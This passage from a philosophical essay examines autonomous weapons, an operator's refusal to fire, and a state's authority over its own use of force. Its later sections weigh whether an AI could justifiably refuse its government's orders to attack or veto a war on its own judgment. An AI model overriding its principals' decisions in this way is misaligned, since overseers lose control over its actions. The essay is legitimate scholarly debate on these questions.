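The villagers could object that this makes refusal sound harmless. If only she can stop the rockets and she does not fire, some of them will die, and knowing that somebody else launched the rockets will not comfort them. They may also have a claim to her help. Eggert holds that third parties can have a duty to defend victims when this does not demand too much of them. Becoming a killer may be too much to demand of a conscript who has always opposed killing. A volunteer who took the post knowing that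 a village would depend on her has a weaker case for refusing, because she could have turned the post down before anyone relied on her.

Villagers who share her opposition to killing could, on Parry's account, refuse to be defended, and she would then have no duty to fire for their sake. But they could not refuse for their neighbours, and a village will almost always contain someone who wants protection, or a child too young to refuse it.

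The conflict is much easier to resolve if the AI can fire the weapon itself. The army can then relieve her and let the AI stop the truck, which saves the villagers without making her kill. Her integrity gives her a claim to refuse to fire, but not to prevent anyone else from defending the village. For the same reason, she must refuse openly and in time for the AI to take over. If she quietly lets the truck pass and reports that she lost sight of it, she deprives the villagers of a defence they would otherwise have had.

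The operator has a stronger claim to hold fire than to fire, and it is strongest when someone or something else can take her place. But when she can be replaced, her refusal does less to stop an unjust war. McMahan hopes that soldiers will refuse to fight in unjust wars, making such wars rarer. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that autonomous weapons would weaken this check, since an army with enough of them could excuse every soldier who objected and keep fighting.

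## A state's claim to decide on its own use of force

The operator has no claim to kill the people in the truck by mistake, but her government sent her, perhaps after a vote in parliament. Stilz thinks a legitimate state keeps its claim to decide even when it decides badly, and Wellman agrees as long as the state violates nobody's rights. If they are right, a people might have a claim to control its armed forces that no individual soldier has.

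Suppose a foreign army occupies a mountain province without firing a shot and announces that it now governs there. The country's AI, whose forecasts have been very accurate, predicts that the invaders will run out of fuel and go home within two months. Driving them out now would kill about 3,000 people. Parliament debates the forecast and votes to fight.

Parliament has decided whether to fight, but somebody must still decide what losses to accept and for what ends, for example whether retaking the provincial capital this week is worth the lives of 500 of the country's soldiers. Whenever a weapon is ready to fire, somebody must also decide whether the person or vehicle in its sights is a lawful target.

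### Whether to fight, what to lose and whom to attack

Estlund (2025), in *The Weight of Authority in War*, suggests that a society should get to decide whether anyone defends its independence by force. If so, a citizen who shoots at invaders without orders may be doing wrong where a soldier under orders would not. Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, agrees that the decision belongs to the community, because its members have an interest in making such decisions together. Someone who fights on behalf of a people that has chosen not to resist violates that people's right. The right belongs to the people, not the state, so they keep it even if a foreign power abolishes their institutions.

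A state has a claim to decide on its own use of force that no individual soldier has, and this claim is strongest when the people refuse to fight. If parliament had voted against resisting an invasion, the AI that runs the country's drones could not justifiably attack the invaders, even if it correctly predicted that people would later be glad of the attack. But the majority can refuse only the defence of the country's independence. If the invaders started killing villagers, the villagers could defend themselves, and voters in the capital could not give up that protection on their behalf.

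Self-government also supports letting humans decide what losses to accept. The AI can forecast how many soldiers will die retaking the provincial capital, but the citizens may have no settled view of how much the city is worth to them until they decide. They also bear the losses, though unequally, since a conscript who opposed the war may die in it while a pensioner who voted for it stays at home. But they have no such authority over other people's losses, so they cannot decide for foreign children that the city is worth those children's lives.

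Whether a truck is carrying rockets is a question of fact, which even a unanimous vote in parliament cannot change. If the people voted to fight an army and not to kill villagers, an AI that classifies the truck correctly helps them carry out that decision and does not replace their will with its own.

A critic could object that calling a truck a "lawful target" requires judgment as well as facts. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), a truck is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Even then, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with that advantage. If the truck is carrying ammunition past a school, no sensor can measure how much expected harm would be excessive.

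This is a good objection to treating targeting as a matter of perception. A government can still settle many of these questions beforehand, for example by forbidding any strike likely to kill a child, and the AI can then apply the rule. It can't settle others in advance, such as how much destroying a bridge would help, because the answer depends on the commander's plan, which may change by the hour. Humans therefore have a reason to keep control of the plan.

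But the attacker is not automatically entitled to decide a question just because it is a question of value. Whether a child's death would be excessive depends partly on what the attacker owes the child, and the attacker's fellow citizens cannot settle that by voting. They may hold their army to a stricter standard than the law requires, but they have no right to choose a laxer one.

### When a mistaken order binds a soldier

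Suppose a soldier has read the AI's forecast and rightly believes that the war is unnecessary, but parliament has ordered him to fight. Estlund argues in *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007) that such an order can bind him even though it is mistaken.

Estlund starts with a jailer called Jason, who has watched a trial on television and can see that the jury has convicted an innocent man. The trial was fair and the jurors did their best. Jason could let the man escape his 20-year sentence, and no one would know he did it on purpose. Estlund thinks Jason should keep him locked up. For readers who disagree, he adds a version in which the prisoner did embezzle $1,000 but deserves at most five years. Hardly anyone thinks a jailer should release prisoners whenever he thinks they have served long enough.

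The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. A jailer ought to carry out the sentence of a fair trial, even if he rightly thinks it mistaken.
2. The sentence binds him because the trial was an honest and competent attempt to punish only the guilty.
3. A country can make a similar attempt to fight only just wars.
4. So an order to fight can bind a soldier even if the war is unjust, provided that the mistake is not too great.

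To support the second premise, Estlund imagines a country that decides whom to imprison by popular vote. People vote for whoever they want locked up, and even the defendant gets a vote. The procedure is fair, but nobody is trying to find out who is guilty, so the results give Jason no reason to jail anyone. By the same reasoning, soldiers are not bound to fight merely because their people want to. Somebody must have made a serious effort to find out whether the war is just, which Estlund thinks requires open and often adversarial public debate.

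The last premise also limits which orders soldiers must obey, even when the orders come from a good procedure. Estlund thinks soldiers may have to obey an order to give prisoners two meals a day when justice requires three. They may even have to attack a civilian whom their commanders have mistaken, not too unreasonably, for a combatant. But they need not obey if the order would be far from just even if the commanders were right about the facts, or if the commanders' view of the facts is far from reasonable.

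A state's claim to decide on its own use of force comes closer to a right to err than any claim the operator has. Estlund holds that a nation that meets his conditions is entitled to have its decision carried out even when the decision is a mistake. It holds this entitlement against its own soldiers, who may not thwart the decision on the grounds that they would have made a better one.

### If the better procedure includes an AI

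Estlund's standard is a threshold for competence, so parliament does not lose its authority merely because an AI would decide better. But competence depends partly on what evidence is available. A court that refused to look at a DNA test would no longer be competently trying to convict only the guilty, and a parliament that sent people to kill without looking at a reliable forecast would fail in much the same way.

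In the example, parliament looked at the forecast and voted to fight anyway. If most members disbelieved the forecast despite its record and without any particular reason for doubt, their mistake may be too unreasonable for the order to bind the soldier. If they believed it but thought two months of foreign rule worse than 3,000 deaths, their error is about values. The order then binds him only if fighting is close to a just response to an occupation that will soon end by itself.

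A state might go further and let the AI decide whether to go to war. Estlund rejects rule by the wise because reasonable people disagree about who the wise are. An AI's record could end some of that disagreement, but more easily about targets than about whether to fight. An army can compare thousands of the AI's classifications of trucks with what the trucks turned out to carry. Wars are few and unlike one another, and nobody can see how a war that did not happen would have gone. Reasonable doubt about the AI's judgement can therefore last much longer on whether to fight than on targets.

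Estlund's defence of the state's authority over its soldiers is awkward for the operator, because it can also require her to defer to the AI. Suppose her country adopts, after proper debate, a procedure in which the AI classifies every truck. If she disagrees with a classification, she is in Jason's position, and by Estlund's reasoning she should not substitute her own judgement for the AI's.

It also leaves some room for an operator who refuses to kill. Estlund assumes for the sake of argument that nobody should force a jailer to carry out an unjust sentence that deeply offends him, or punish him for refusing. He adds that soldiers often know things a country needs to hear before it goes to war, so their dissent can improve its decisions. A country with an army of machines would need another source of this information.

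### Presumptive duties

Lefkowitz (2010) replies in *Legitimate Authority, Following Orders, and Wars of Questionable Justice* that Estlund's own theory allows soldiers to assess whether their wars are just. McMahan (2007) goes further, holding that most people who fight in unjust wars act impermissibly, although many have an excuse.

Renzo (2018), in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars*, takes a position between Estlund's and McMahan's. Renzo argues that a legitimate state acting in good faith gives its soldiers a real duty to fight even when the war is unjust, but that a weightier duty not to help kill innocent people can override it. In Renzo's comparison, a man who has promised to turn on his neighbour's sprinklers must do so unless he learns that the switch will electrocute the woman next door.

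According to Renzo, a soldier may weigh these duties against each other only once he is justified in believing, and sufficiently confident, that the state has made a mistake. Until then he should obey. Revisionists such as McMahan reverse this default and say that soldiers who are unsure should not fight. Renzo replies that under their rule, a state could not count on its soldiers in a war that really was necessary to prevent a catastrophe.

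A reliable AI would change how often soldiers meet Renzo's threshold. If parliament ignores the AI's forecast, any soldier who reads it may have both the justification and the confidence needed to refuse to fight, but if parliament follows it, a soldier who disagrees will rarely have either. A state's authority over its army would then depend heavily on whether it had followed the AI's forecast.

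A perfect forecast would not settle every disagreement about the use of force. In *War, Legitimacy, and Democracy*, Christiano (2025) imagines a country debating whether to strike first. One group thinks a probable attack justifies striking first, and the other would do so only if an attack were nearly certain. After a lively debate, the group that wants to strike wins the vote. If an AI put the probability of an attack at 70 percent, both groups could believe it and still disagree.

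Christiano thinks the losing side in a fair vote may have a duty to obey the result, because that is how citizens treat one another as equals. This argument is the best case for a people's claim to decide for itself, since no fact the AI knows would settle the matter. But the people the country is about to bomb took no part in the vote.

### Killing to keep a government

Even if the soldier must obey parliament, parliament still needs a justification for killing the invaders. In *Understanding the Political Defensive Privilege*, Emerton and Handfield (2014) distinguish several things a country might be defending. If invaders come to murder people or drive them from their homes, the victims may fight back as individuals, and their state may fight for them. But many wars are about who governs. In what they call a "mere change of government", the invaders replace the people in charge and leave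 everyone else where they are. The invaders may threaten some soldiers and officials who refuse to make way, but those threats seem too slight to justify a war.

A country that fights such an invasion therefore needs a further permission, the political defensive privilege. The country must be justified in endangering its own people to defend its institutions, and those institutions must be valuable enough to justify exposing the invaders to lethal force. Self-government helps justify endangering the country's own people, since they can decide together to run the risk, but it does less to justify endangering the invaders, who have not agreed to that risk.

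Emerton and Handfield argue that liberals who value a state only for protecting individual rights cannot explain why it may kill to stop an equally liberal neighbour from taking over. They defend "prosaic statism", the view that states are valuable for the ordinary things they do, such as keeping people safe and fed. They add that institutions shape what people need, so that a free choice of occupation, for example, matters more in an industrial economy than among subsistence farmers. On their view, even many illiberal states may defend themselves, because outsiders who replace a government are likely to disrupt the arrangements people's lives depend on and to meet lasting resistance.

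This view protects many states but gives them little room to err. Emerton and Handfield treat the fit between a people and its institutions as an empirical matter to weigh case by case. If an AI could show that the mountain province would do better under the invaders, even after counting the disruption, the country would lose its permission to fight for the province. Its citizens might sincerely believe they were defending something precious, but they would be wrong about the fact their permission depended on.

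Renzo gives the decision itself more weight. He thinks a person might, as a last resort, kill someone who violently prevented her from making important decisions with her family, such as where to live or how to raise the children. Citizens have a similar interest in deciding things together, and a conqueror who prevents this harms each of them. Although Stilz lets a people govern itself unjustly, Renzo notes that she is stricter than he is about war, and permits national defence only if giving way would probably lead to deaths or injuries, not for the sake of independence alone.

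Estlund thinks this sort of restriction has a serious drawback. He imagines a country called Crushia that invades Nukraine, with casualty figures modelled on Russia's war in Ukraine. At least a million Crushian soldiers kill or severely injure about 450,000 people, an average of fewer than 0.45 people per soldier. Most of the soldiers are conscripts with no reasonable choice, and at any given moment hardly any of them are about to hurt anyone. If only threats to life and limb could justify killing them, Nukraine would have to surrender almost without a fight. Many people will find that hard to accept. They may conclude that independence is worth killing for, and that a soldier may kill for it only under orders. Estlund suggests that if orders can make killing permissible in that case, they might also do so when the order is a mistake.

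Renzo replies that a condition for doing something need not be a reason to do it. In many countries a person must be 18 to drink in a bar, but turning 18 is no reason to have a drink. Similarly, a war of national defence may require the people's decision, but the harm the invaders would do has to justify the killing. This seems right. In the mountain province, parliament's vote may give the army an authorisation that no partisan has, but it cannot make 3,000 deaths necessary if the invaders are about to leave. Parliament is like the guard who shoots although he knows the steel shutter will fall, though two months of occupation is a more serious harm than a bruise.

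### The people who had no vote

Jason's prisoner lives under the court that wrongly convicted him. Renzo points out that the prisoner may therefore have a duty to accept the court's decisions, including the mistaken ones, for the same reason that Jason has a duty to enforce them. A foreigner killed in a mistaken war has no such duty. Suppose the country in Christiano's example strikes first against a neighbour that never meant to attack. The neighbour's soldiers and civilians had no duty to obey the country's parliament, and the parliament's honest mistake did not take away any of their rights.

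Renzo's own theory can explain why a soldier who obeys is not at fault, but it does not remove this difficulty, because the soldier's victims keep their right not to be killed. Kutz (2025), in *Soldiers and Moral Tragedy*, sees the soldier's position as a tragic choice. As Renzo describes this view, the soldier wrongs somebody whatever he does, which is why he should feel regret and his victims can forgive him. Renzo replies that if a soldier confidently and rightly believes that a war is unjust and fights anyway, the people he kills have a fair complaint, but if he refuses, his fellow citizens can hardly complain that he should have helped to kill innocent people.

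Renzo's earlier article also offers a reason that foreigners might accept. As Christiano explains it, legitimate states rarely start unjust wars, so everyone is safer, including people in other countries, if such states have the authority to order their citizens to fight. Christiano doubts this, partly because a state might be able to suppress violence at home with its police, without the power to wage war. He also asks why states' authority should not be limited to wars that are just.

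Even if Renzo is right, his reason depends on results. Foreigners have no stake in whether the procedure that protects them expresses another country's will. If giving an AI a veto led to fewer unjust wars, they would be safer still, and Renzo's reason would favour the veto.

Democratic arguments also fail to support a state's claim to decide on its own use of force, because they concern what citizens owe one another. Christiano accepts that duties to the victims of an unjust war are independent of what citizens owe one another, and that no vote can set them aside. Giving foreigners a vote would not be enough either, since a large country could outvote a small one and then bomb it.

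So a people has a much stronger claim to decide against fighting than to decide to attack. An AI that took a country into a war it had voted against would violate that claim. An AI that refused to launch an attack it knew to be unjust would frustrate the voters, but they have no claim to carry out that attack. They could object that a country whose weapons can refuse orders has lost control of its own defence. That is a strong objection to an AI that might be wrong or might obey somebody else. If the AI does know better, the objection is strongest in cases like the 70 percent forecast, where the AI would impose its own view of how much risk a country must tolerate by refusing.

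### What governments say about human control

International law recognises a right of states to use force. The UN Charter, as Emerton and Handfield quote it, preserves an "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" if an armed attack occurs. That right concerns whether to fight, while rules about weapons rest on other reasons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, published its position on autonomous weapons in May 2021. It defines these as weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention after someone activates them. It called for binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that target people. For the rest, it wanted to limit the kinds of target, where, for how long and on what scale armies use the weapons, and their use near civilians. It also wanted humans to supervise them and be able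 to switch them off in time.

The Red Cross gave legal, humanitarian and ethical reasons for this. Users may be unable to predict or limit what such a weapon will do, which endangers civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight. It also objected to leaving life-and-death decisions to sensors and software. The worry about unpredictability would fade if the weapons became reliable enough. The ethical objection might not, but like Susienka's argument about dignity, it is made for the sake of the people in the truck. Neither reason gives the operator or her government a right to choose the wrong target. The definition also excludes systems that only advise the operator or stop her from firing.

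Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years. In 2019 the states in those talks adopted guiding principles. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This is a reason to hold somebody accountable for each strike. A commander can answer for relying on an AI's classification, and would have more to answer for if he had ignored a correct one.

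In 2023 governments asked an expert group in Geneva to work out elements of an international instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. The group's mandate does not establish a right of states to make their own targeting mistakes, and it leaves the content of any rules to the negotiations. Without a binding text, states would keep more of their current freedom to choose their weapons, but existing law would still limit whom they may attack.
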